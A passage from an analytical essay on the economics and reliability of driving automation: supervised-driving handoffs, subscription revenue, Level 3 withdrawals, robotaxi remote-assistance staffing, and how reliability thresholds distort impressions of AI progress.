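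Knowing about the handoff problem may not be enough to avoid it. Raffi Krikorian, who used to run Uber's self-driving division and trained people to intervene in its cars, crashed his own Tesla into a wall after three years of using FSD. He felt the car behave oddly in a turn but took the wheel too late. In an article that *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* quotes, he wrote that "we are asking humans to supervise systems designed to make supervision feel pointless". He also cited an IIHS study in which drivers became more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control.

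### Are the driver and the machine safer together?

Some carmakers reply that a person and a machine together are safer than a person alone, even if the person supervises imperfectly. They could be right, since the system never gets tired and may prevent more crashes than the driver's inattention allows. But General Motors told Claims Journal that its Super Cruise was meant to improve the driving experience and was not a safety feature.

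Tesla's claims are the boldest. Its chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using FSD was ten times safer than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk showed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. In a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal listed several flaws in these comparisons, drawing largely on an investigation by Reuters:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones.
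- It compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is much older and lacks modern safety features.
- It counted a crash only if FSD had been on within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. A driver who takes over from a failing system may crash more than five seconds later.
- Its automatic reports can miss crashes that destroy the car's communication equipment.

These flaws make the size of Tesla's advantage unreliable, but they don't show that FSD is more dangerous than driving by hand. The official crash reports can't show which is safer either. According to the NTSB, Tesla accounts for 2,439, or about 85%, of the Level 2 incidents that companies reported between July 2021 and December 2025. But its cars report most crashes automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later. NHTSA also doesn't require companies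 to report how far their customers drive with the systems on, so nobody can turn the counts into crash rates.

A fair comparison would need the miles driven with the system on and off, broken down by type of road, weather and age of car, and a consistent definition of a crash. Researchers can already do some of this for robotaxis. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places, which was possible because Waymo's mileage was available.

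Even good mileage data could mislead, because drivers choose when to switch on a supervised system and may do so mostly on easy roads. A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Tesla could give free access to FSD to half of a group of owners, chosen at random, and count every crash in both halves, whether or not FSD was on. Shladover gives a rate of one injury crash per 61,000 hours for human drivers. At that rate, if each person drove an hour a day, a year-long trial with about 60,000 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in injury crashes. This seems feasible, since *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* gives the number of FSD customers as 1.1 million. A similar trial of fatal crashes would need about 3.5 million people in each half.

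### Why checking a draft is easier

People can also become careless when they check text and code, but they can take as long as they need. The drivers in the Volvo experiments had about three seconds to react after the car in front moved aside. With more time, they might well have understood the situation.

A supervising driver also has to stay ready throughout the trip and catch each failure the first time, because nobody else will catch it before it does harm, and nobody can undo a collision.

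Bainbridge recommended that a failing process shut down automatically, without relying on its operator to step in, where shutting down is simple and inexpensive. Stopping a writing tool causes almost no disruption, but a car at highway speed has to find a safe place to stop. A car that can always do this without help no longer needs a supervisor.

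## What driving assistance sold for

Many people pay for driving automation that they have to supervise, even though they supervise it badly. Their spending is evidence that the automation has value before it can replace the driver. Automatic emergency braking is stronger evidence, because it prevents crashes without taking over the driving.

In partially automated cars, emergency braking prevents crashes, supervised driving adds comfort, and Level 3 lets the driver look away until prompted. Only Level 3 gives drivers time for something else, yet carmakers have struggled to sell it.

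### Crash prevention

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. In a 2017 study of police-reported crashes, Cicchino of IIHS found that cars with both a collision warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often than cars with neither, and cars with only a warning did so 27% less often. In 2025, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA found that AEB prevented 46% of such crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. It reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 9%.

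A system that misses half of all rear-end crashes would make a terrible chauffeur. It works well as a backstop because the person drives and the machine checks. When the machine misses a danger, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it. If AEB prevents a share e of the crashes that a driver would otherwise have, its benefit per trip is

S = e × h × L − F

where h is the share of trips on which the driver alone would crash, L is the loss from a crash, and F is the average cost per trip of braking for no reason. The benefit from prevented crashes rises in proportion to e, so a system that prevents half of them is worth about half as much as a perfect one. There is no threshold.

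False alarms must be rare, since needless hard braking annoys drivers and can cause rear-end collisions. But the manufacturer can program the system to brake only when it detects a hazard with high confidence, and leave doubtful cases to the driver, who is already in control.

Sales figures barely reflect the value of automatic emergency braking. In 2016, 20 carmakers agreed to make it standard on nearly all new US cars by 2022, so few buyers pay for it separately. In 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule requiring more capable systems and estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

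### Super Cruise subscribers

Some drivers pay for automation that they have to supervise. General Motors' Super Cruise lets them take their hands off the wheel, but not their eyes off the road, on more than 750,000 miles of mapped roads in the United States and Canada. GM ended 2025 with more than 620,000 subscribers, 80% more than a year earlier, and earned about $234 million from the system that year (George, 2026, *How General Motors Is Turning Software And Subscriptions Into A Money Machine*).

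Fortune (2026) gave a much lower count of more than 120,000 users, but the revenue fits the higher count. Growth of 80% implies about 344,000 subscribers at the start of 2025 and an average of roughly 480,000 over the year. Revenue per subscriber is then about $485 for the year, or $40 a month, which matches the approximate subscription price George gives, whereas 120,000 users would imply $1,950 each for the year.

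Many of these subscribers didn't sign up separately, because a new car with Super Cruise comes with three years of prepaid service. Its buyer counts as a subscriber even if they wanted the car for other reasons. GM spreads the revenue from that service over the three years. It reported $5.4 billion in deferred revenue, which is money for services it has yet to provide, but that figure covers all its connected services, including in-car Wi-Fi.

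Renewals are better evidence of demand. GM's chief financial officer, Paul Jacobson, said that slightly more than 40% of customers who had bought their cars secondhand kept paying after the three years. That rate does not cover people who bought their cars new. Owners do use the system, having driven 1 billion miles with it hands-free by spring 2026, according to MarketBeat (2026).

GM expected almost $400 million from Super Cruise in 2026. It added 50,000 subscribers in the first quarter, according to the Miami Herald's *GM plans to bring autonomous driving to both gas-powered and electric vehicles* (2026), and Wheelfront reported that it was on pace to pass 850,000 by the end of the year. Four quarters like the first would bring the total to about 820,000, so the forecast assumes faster growth. There is some sign of this in the *Q2 2026 Letter to Shareholders*, where Barra (2026), GM's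 chief executive, reported the best quarter and first half yet for new vehicles with the system. Super Cruise and OnStar, GM's connected-car service, together earned more than $800 million in the third quarter, according to AlphaSense's *General Motors Co Earnings* (2026), but that total does not show how much came from Super Cruise.

### Tesla's subscription count

Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions to FSD in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year (Lambert, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, 2026). Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) put the count at 1.48 million a quarter earlier. According to a footnote in that update, the count excludes free trials but includes people who paid upfront. Someone who bought FSD outright years ago, for as much as $15,000, therefore still counts as a subscriber but pays nothing more. The definition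 comes from Elon Musk's 2025 pay package, which sets 10 million active subscriptions as one of its milestones.

About 70% of the 1.1 million FSD subscriptions Tesla counted at the end of 2025 were outright purchases, according to Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time*. That left roughly 330,000 people paying monthly. By the third quarter of 2026, about 875,000 people were paying monthly, just over half of the total. Stumpf estimates in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that they would bring in about $1.04 billion a year at $99 a month.

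This estimate is rough because it applies the US price to every country and assumes that nobody cancels. Tesla does not yet disclose how many people do. The estimate comes to about $260 million a quarter, or 1.3% of the $20.56 billion in automotive revenue that *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026) gives for the third quarter.

The number of customers paying monthly more than doubled in nine months, but Tesla had also changed what it sold. It stopped offering FSD as a one-time purchase in February 2026, so new customers can only subscribe. It had also ended its simpler Autopilot features, in what George calls an apparent push toward FSD subscriptions. Both changes may have helped raise the share of new North American cars delivered with a subscription, which passed 55% in the second quarter and 75% in the third. Lambert points out that Tesla does not define the 75% figure, and every new Tesla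 comes with a free month of FSD.

Hundreds of thousands of the people in the count bought FSD on the promise that it would eventually drive without supervision, which Tesla has yet to deliver. Their payments partly reflect hopes for full automation, so they are weak evidence of the value of supervised driving. Monthly subscriptions are better evidence, because anyone who wants only unsupervised driving can wait to subscribe until it arrives.

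### Why Level 3 sold poorly

Level 3 has not outsold supervised driving, which suggests that buyers don't simply want as much automation as possible. Mercedes-Benz dropped its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, from the updated S-Class in 2026, and BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had already shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, citing high costs, the difficulty of validating the system and limited consumer interest, according to analysts at S&P Global.

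BMW replaced its Level 3 system with a Level 2 system it had introduced in the iX3, an electric SUV. The table uses details from electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*.

| | Personal Pilot L3 | Motorway Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 3 | 2 |
| What the driver may do | Read emails, but must be ready to take over | Let go of the wheel, but must watch the road |
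| Top speed | 60 km/h (37 mph) | 130 km/h (81 mph) |
| Price | €6,000 | €1,450 in the iX3, including city features |

On a motorway, a system limited to 60 km/h is useful only in slow traffic. Its €6,000 price comes to €125 a month over four years, so a driver who spends two hours a month in such traffic would pay about €63 for each hour of freed attention. The Level 2 system costs about €30 a month, so someone who drives on motorways for ten hours a month would pay about €3 an hour for comfort.

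Drive Pilot worked at up to 95 km/h (59 mph) in Germany. In the United States it was limited to 40 mph and worked only in California and Nevada, according to WardsAuto. Early Level 3 systems also needed good weather and approved motorways, and S&P Global says they regularly switched off. Frequent interruptions make the time between them less useful, because someone who may have to drive again in a few minutes can answer an email but can hardly settle into serious work.

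Level 3 also needs more hardware, because the car has to keep driving safely until its driver is ready to take over. WardsAuto reports that turning Mercedes' newest Level 2 system into a Level 3 one would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power. The first Level 3 cars carried lidar, which measures distance with lasers, along with radar, cameras and powerful computers.

Under supervised driving the driver remains responsible, but while a Level 3 system is on, the manufacturer is responsible for the driving. Level 3 therefore moves much of L, the loss from a missed error in the earlier model, from the customer to the manufacturer. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by allowing the system only at low speeds, in good weather and on simple roads, but those limits also exclude most of the hours customers would want to pay for.

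Regulation widens the difference. A United Nations standard now allows Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h, but each country has to write it into national law, and only a few, including Germany and the Czech Republic, have done so. BMW can offer its Level 2 system in 60 countries under a separate UN standard.

These withdrawals do not show that people place little value on freed attention. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was not yet enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, but the system BMW had been selling was expensive and designed for traffic jams. Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system that works at up to 81 mph, and GM aims to offer a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road by 2028. Sales of those systems would be a fairer test of how much people value freed attention. S&P Global expects Level 3 to remain a small niche until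 at least 2030, while advanced Level 2 systems become mainstream.

### Comfort and labour

A more automated system is not necessarily more valuable. Automatic emergency braking saves lives, though it has no SAE level. BMW's Level 3 system required less of the driver than its successor does, but it covered far less driving and cost four times as much.

Whether driving is threshold-valued also depends on who is driving. Suppose a private owner drives 30 hours a month and values freed attention at $10 an hour, so a perfect system would be worth $300 a month. If they pay $99 a month for FSD, they must already be getting at least 33% of that value. Under the earlier definition, a threshold-valued task gives less than a tenth of its full value below the threshold, so this owner's driving does not qualify.

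Now suppose that a taxi company pays a driver $20 an hour for 200 hours a month. A perfect system would save it $4,000. Even if the driver's comfort were worth $99 a month to the company, supervised driving would provide only 2.5% of the full value. The same software can therefore be a reasonable purchase for a commuter and nearly useless to a taxi company. (The hours and wages are invented, and owners who don't subscribe presumably value FSD at less than $99.)

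The market for supervised driving is still small next to that for language models. Anthropic's revenue alone in the third quarter of 2026 was about 65 times the estimate for monthly FSD payments. Tesla's sales help test whether distribution and permits were the main obstacles in driving, since FSD largely avoids both. The 1.74 million subscriptions equal only about 17% of the 10.2 million vehicles Tesla has delivered. The share among owners who could subscribe must be higher, because some of those cars are off the road, too old to run the software or in countries that have not approved it. FSD is available in only nine EU countries, for example. Even so, most Tesla owners do not buy supervised driving, although it is easy to distribute.

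The third premise largely holds, because the sales do not show that supervised driving frees any time or that people supervise well. A delivery company that subscribed would still have to pay its driver for every hour on the road. The sales do show that a product can sell without saving time. There is no convincing evidence that supervised automation is safer than driving by hand, so customers are most plausibly buying comfort, along with some novelty and, at Tesla, the hope that the car will eventually drive itself.

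## Robotaxis and the saving that comes when the driver leaves

A taxi company wants automation mainly so that it can stop paying drivers, whereas a commuter may pay for comfort. According to the fourth premise, the company saves that money only once the driver leaves the car. Wage calculations support this, but wages are only one of a robotaxi company's costs, and a company can operate without drivers on some streets long before its cars can drive themselves everywhere.

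### The wage saved per hour

Suppose that one paid person covers n cars and earns w an hour, the same as a driver would. Labour then costs w/n per car-hour instead of w, and the company saves

saving = w × (1 − 1/n)

If a company pays $25 an hour for a safety driver in every car, it saves nothing, because each person still covers only one car. If one person outside the cars can cover five of them at the same pay, the company saves $20 an hour per car. At forty cars per person, it saves about $24.40.

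Moving people out of the cars and assigning each person to five cars saves 80% of the wage cost per car. Assigning each person to forty cars instead saves only another 17.5% of the original cost.

The formula leaves out the cost of the car. In 2019 a Waymo vehicle might have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's camera-only approach added perhaps $2,000, according to Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. If a car works ten hours a day for five years, $100,000 comes to about $5.50 an hour, more than a fifth of the wage saved, while $2,000 comes to 11 cents. Waymo still defends the more expensive approach. Its head of onboard software said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that its cars see far better with cameras, lidar and radar together, and that better AI cannot replace detailed maps.

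The formula also leaves out many staff. In 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers for every car. DSHR's Blog (2023) calculated that, if those workers earned the $18 an hour of an Uber driver, a robotaxi would leave its operator $162 a day worse off than a car with a driver. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that he believed the count included people who clean, charge and maintain the cars. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces his comment.

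Vogt's reply shows that most of these people weren't helping the cars to drive, but Cruise still had to pay them, whereas an Uber driver cleans and refuels the car for no extra wage. The figure of 1.5 workers per car reduces the saving less if it counts everyone on the payroll, because a car can run for more hours a week than an employee works. At 40 hours a week each, 1.5 workers provide 60 hours of labour, so a car on the road for 112 hours a week would still save 46% of a driver's wage.

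### What remote staff may do

When a robotaxi is unsure what to do, it can ask for remote assistance. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how this works. Waymo's reply describes a typical request:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request to a pool of staff.
2. It stays in control while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers.
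3. If it doesn't, a person looks at the scene and replies within seconds, perhaps by suggesting a path around the obstacle.
4. The car checks the advice against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The person returns to the pool and takes a request from another car.

Waymo's staff do not steer or brake. The company has a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used this only in training. Tesla's staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph.

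Connection delays make it safer for remote staff to advise a car than to drive it. Signals between Waymo's cars and its staff in the Philippines typically take a quarter of a second each way, during which a car at 30 mph travels 11 feet. The delay hardly matters when staff are telling a car whether a lane is closed, but it could matter a great deal if they were driving and a child ran into the road.

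Remote assistants also avoid the tedious part of supervised driving, which is watching for failures. They may still lack context, since they join a scene they haven't been following. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. One incident can't show how often this goes wrong, and every company refused to disclose how often its staff intervene.

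### How many cars one person can cover

Cruise disclosed more about remote assistance than its successors have. In 2023 its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. It also reported a session every four or five miles and roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If requests had arrived without gaps or overlaps, one person could have covered 25 to 50 cars. Vogt said Cruise employed more people than that because a small fleet has to cope with bursts of requests.

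A larger fleet can share its staff more efficiently. Suppose that each car needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others, and that the company wants enough staff to meet demand 99.9% of the time. A fleet of 20 cars needs four assistants, or one for every five cars. A fleet of 2,000 needs about 85, or one for roughly every 24. (A power cut that confuses hundreds of cars at once would break the assumption of independence.)

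Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is 43 cars per assistant, but the number in service per assistant must be lower because some cars are always charging, being cleaned or waiting for repairs. Waymo also said its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. If they averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 were moving at a time on average, or 23 per assistant.

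China long required about one remote operator for every three cars but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress, a commentary site. The table uses the same $25 wage for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Cars per person | Saving per car-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | 1 | $0 |
| China's former rule | About 3 | $16.67 |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | $23.33 to $23.75 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 23, and at most 43 | $23.91 to $24.42 |

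The uncertainty about Waymo's staffing changes the saving by only about 50 cents an hour. For the same reason, Vogt saw little financial benefit in reducing remote assistance much further. Going from 20 cars per person to 40 would have saved about 63 cents per car-hour.

Karpathy was more sceptical in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Describing the remote centres that support driverless cars, he said that "we haven't actually removed the person, we've moved them" out of sight. He added that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo.

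He was right that people remain involved, and the companies invite suspicion by keeping secret how often those people intervene. But Waymo has removed most of the driving labour. A taxi driver has to be there for the whole ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is about 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides Waymo reported at the time.

Karpathy also called robotaxi deployments "pretty minimal", which is no longer a fair description. Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week in November 2026 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). It operates in 15 US cities, up from six in February (Hong, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). But Americans take more than 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips a year, according to Miller, so Waymo still provides less than 1% of them.

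### Full reliability, but only somewhere

Robotaxi companies reached this scale by starting in easy places. Cruise's first paid driverless service ran at night on selected San Francisco streets. Six months later, after more than 600,000 driverless miles, Cruise (2022) asked California for permission to run all day and at up to 35 mph. It said it had proved its cars in simple environments before gradually moving to more complex ones.

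Waymo and Cruise avoided some streets altogether. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that in 2022 and 2023 he saw their empty cars every time he left home, but never on his own San Francisco block, which is hard even for people to drive on.

In Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* (about 2021), Shladover expected this approach to last for years. He wrote that driverless operation would be feasible only in good weather, suitable traffic and carefully mapped areas. Weather is harder to exclude than a difficult street, because fog can arrive during a trip. Fortune (2023) reported that five Waymo cars became disoriented in San Francisco's fog that year and blocked traffic.

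A robotaxi company can serve only trips that both start and end inside its service area, so its share of a city's trips is smaller than the share of the city it covers. If trips were spread evenly and people's destinations did not depend on where they started, a company covering a third of the city could serve a ninth of the trips, and one covering two thirds could serve four ninths. Many real trips are short, so the actual shares are probably higher. The company still earns something from a small area and more from each extension.

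"All-or-nothing" is a misleading description of driverless cars, because a company can automate some streets fully and leave the rest to human drivers. The phrase is nearly right for any particular street, since a taxi that still needs its driver there saves no wages. Waymo needed very high reliability only in the places where it chose to operate, and it began collecting driverless fares in the Phoenix suburbs when its cars could not have handled most American roads.

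In the earlier definition of a threshold-valued task, p is the reliability on the cases a system accepts. A company can therefore raise p by choosing easy streets, without improving its software, so success in the first few cities is weak evidence of how soon its cars will handle the hardest streets. Each new city also brings its own costs. Waymo told Markey that it employs local drivers to validate its technology, electricians to build charging stations, and mechanics, cleaners and security staff.

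### Freight on fixed routes

The work is even easier to divide by place in trucking. A taxi has to go wherever its passenger asks within the service area, while a freight company can run trucks between the same two depots. Shladover pointed out that long-haul trucks face simpler traffic than city taxis, particularly if both depots connect directly to a highway. Trucks can also drive very cautiously because they carry no impatient passengers.

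Aurora, one of the companies that answered Markey, began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Aurora (2026) says that its remote staff work 12-hour shifts, day and night, and can advise a truck only when it requests help, for instance at an unusual road closure. They cannot drive it. If nobody responds, the truck is designed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

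Dividing a route at a depot also avoids the handoff problem. A person can drive the difficult miles through a city, park, and let the truck drive itself on the highway. Control changes while the truck is parked, so nobody has to take the wheel at short notice.

Removing the driver from a truck can save time as well as wages. US rules generally allow a truck driver to drive for at most 11 hours before taking 10 hours off. At 60 mph, a 1,000-mile trip takes one driver about 27 hours, while a driverless truck could finish it in about 17, not counting fuel stops. A truck that drives itself for 99% of the trip but keeps its driver aboard would presumably still have to stop for the 10-hour break.

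Highways are still difficult in some ways, however. Waymo tested for years before opening its freeway service to passengers in California in November 2025, and it soon had trouble with construction zones, which trucks on fixed routes also encounter.

### Cruise closes and Tesla starts

A company can quickly lose the right to operate without drivers, as Cruise did after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. One of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had hit her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise handed over the full video only after the agency asked for it, ten days later. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the company grounded nearly 1,000 cars across the country and that Vogt left the following month.

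California still allowed Cruise to run cars with a driver aboard, but that would have saved no wages. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved the work to driver assistance.

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. According to Miller, it used Model Y cars with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, in an area of about 245 square miles. A monitor in every car keeps n at 1, so the service saved no labour at that stage, even though the driver's seat was empty. Elon Musk said in October 2025 that the monitors would be gone by the end of the year. In its reply to Markey in March 2026, Tesla described the service as fully autonomous since its launch, but did not say how many cars it had or how many ran with no employee inside.

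### Waymo's safety record and freeway pause

Waymo has much stronger evidence of reliability. Sataua reports that, according to Waymo, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so results from older miles may not apply to the current system.

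An average over all those miles can also hide a weakness in one setting. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents would not appear in its crash statistics.

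On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

Construction closures are awkward for a service that automates driving only in certain areas. Waymo can map a difficult street in advance and avoid it, but a work zone may appear overnight. The car then has to detect on the spot that part of its usual area is closed.

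The freeway pause affected only part of Waymo's business. Waymo had offered freeway rides in just five of its operating areas, and its cars kept running on city streets (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On freeways, it went back to testing with specialists behind the wheel, so it is paying for drivers there again for now.

### Whether anyone makes a profit

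None of the American companies described here has published accounts showing a profit from driverless rides. Alphabet, which owns Waymo, reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller businesses. Hong reports that this division had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Chinese robotaxi companies have different wage and equipment costs, so their results could differ.

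Wage savings are small next to that loss. If an average Waymo ride takes half an hour of a car's time, including the drive to the passenger, half a million rides a week save about $80 million a quarter at $24.40 an hour. That is 4% of the division's loss. The comparison is harsh, because the loss also covers other businesses, research and expansion into new cities. But it still means that Karpathy's remark that robotaxis were "not economical" has held up better than his description of them as minimal.

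Investors are still willing to pay for growth. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it took out a $5 billion loan, its first debt financing. Whether growth will help depends on what it costs to run the service in an established city such as Phoenix, excluding research and expansion. Alphabet does not publish that figure. If rides there earn more than they cost, further growth could eventually pay for the research. Otherwise, each new city will add to the losses, even without drivers' wages.

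## How thresholds distort impressions of progress

The fifth premise is that improvements in capability start to raise sales early for writing and coding tools, but late for driving software. If that is right, people who judge AI by its products will think driving software stalled for years and then leapt ahead, even if it improved steadily. Rough measurements of driving reliability broadly support this. Sales of drafting tools can also mislead, for a different reason.

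### Two systems that improve at the same rate

Suppose that a drafting tool and a driving system both start with one error in ten attempts, and that both error rates fall tenfold every two years. The drafting tool's user catches every error, and prompting and checking take a quarter as long as doing the task by hand. By the earlier saving formula, the tool saves p − 0.25 of the manual time. The driving system earns nothing until its error rate falls to one in a million.

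| Year | Error rate | Drafting tool's saving, as a share of manual time | Driving system's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 0.65 | None |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.74 | None |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.749 | None |
| 6 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7499 | None |
| 8 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.74999 | None |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.749999 | Full |

The driving system earns nothing for ten years while its error rate falls by a factor of 100,000. An investor who looked only at income could not tell this project from one that had stopped improving in its first year. When the money arrived, the investor might credit a breakthrough, although the error rate fell tenfold in the last two years, just as it had in the first two.

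The drafting tool offers 87% of its maximum saving on the first day, so it can sell immediately. From year 2 to year 10, the saving per task grows by only 1.4%, while the error rate falls by a factor of 10,000. If customers pay in proportion to the time they save, and sales still grow tenfold over that period, nearly all of the growth must come from more customers or more tasks, which a company can gain without improving its model.

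Some new tasks, however, become possible only because reliability has improved. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the tool's error rate applies to each step, and a person checks only the final result. With an error rate of one in ten, the tool almost never finishes the job correctly. At one in 100, it succeeds 37% of the time and saves 12% of the manual time. At one in 1,000, it succeeds 90% of the time and saves 65%. A job with 1,000 steps goes through the same stages two years later.

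Such long jobs may account for part of Anthropic's growth, but revenue figures alone don't show how much comes from better reliability and how much from more users. Separating the two requires success rates on a fixed set of tasks.

### Counting the nines in driving

The example's threshold of one error in a million was arbitrary. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance (2022) estimated how reliable real drivers are. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. Vance assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which gives one fatal decision in 10 billion, or ten nines of reliability (Vance wrote eleven).

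For comparison, Vance cited success rates of about 99.9% for the best models at reading handwritten digits and 99.997% for text-generation models from Redwood Research, a group working on worst-case reliability. By these figures, human drivers were about 100,000 times more reliable than a very good AI model.

The assumed number of decisions per mile is arbitrary. Drivers would have eight nines of reliability at one decision per mile and twelve at 10,000, though just as many people would die. Measured per hour instead, their reliability is between six and seven nines, based on Shladover's figure of one fatal crash in 3.6 million hours.

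One commenter objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most wrong decisions with a later one. This also weakens the comparison with reading digits, since a driver who misreads a shape in the road can slow down and look again, but a model that misreads a digit has failed the test. Another commenter pointed out that road and vehicle engineers deserve credit for some of the nines.

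The choice of unit no longer matters when researchers compare a robotaxi with human drivers over the same miles. If the car crashes ten times as often as people do, it must cut its crash rate tenfold to match them, whether researchers measure crashes per mile, per hour or per decision. That tenfold cut is equivalent to adding one nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%.

Vance also found very high thresholds outside driving, including for language. Using news reports and some guesswork, Vance estimates in the post that a language model could have no more than one racist outburst per 2.5 billion customer visits if it were to match the staff of McDonald's. Vance had worked on AI for the chain's drive-throughs, where people approved every spoken line in advance and the language model generated no text. Text can therefore be threshold-valued too, if customers hear it before anyone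 checks it.

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy called slow progress toward such thresholds a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine takes about as much work. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

If each additional nine of reliability takes equal work, a chart of success rates makes steady progress look as if it is slowing. The line climbs nine percentage points from 90% to 99%, then less than one point to 99.9%, and after that it looks flat. A chart of failure rates on a logarithmic scale would show a straight line.

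The march of nines also explains why a good demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a car has a serious failure once every 10 hours on average. It will still complete about 95% of 30-minute rides without a serious failure, so one perfect ride hardly distinguishes it from a car that drives as safely as a person. Yet the first car fails about 6,000 times as often as human drivers have injury crashes. If each nine takes two years, closing that gap would take about seven and a half years. Karpathy told Patel that his early Waymo ride had made him think the technology was very close.

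### Pass-or-fail scores

Tests of language models can distort impressions of progress in a similar way. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and larger ones suddenly seemed to have. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

Their explanation starts with a model that gets each token of an answer right with probability p. If the test accepts only answers in which all L tokens are right, and errors are independent, then

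score ≈ p^L

Suppose a model writes a 20-token answer and gets each token right with independent probability p. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, the average number of wrong tokens falls from 4 to 2 to 0.2. A score that counts only fully correct answers rises from 1% to 12% to 82%, so a model that has been improving all along seems to acquire the ability late and quickly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exactly correct answers, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model did better than chance, which had not shown up in smaller tests.

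They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had found in these tests appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the mechanism in general terms. A model of size s has an underlying score Z, which changes smoothly as s grows, but the test reports only

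A = P(Z > τ)

which is the chance that the score exceeds a threshold τ. Robotaxi income behaves in much the same way if Z is the car's reliability and τ is the standard it must meet before the company can remove the driver.

A researcher can switch to a metric that gives partial credit, but a robotaxi company cannot charge for rides until its cars are safe enough. A robotaxi's value therefore does jump at that threshold, even if its ability improves gradually.

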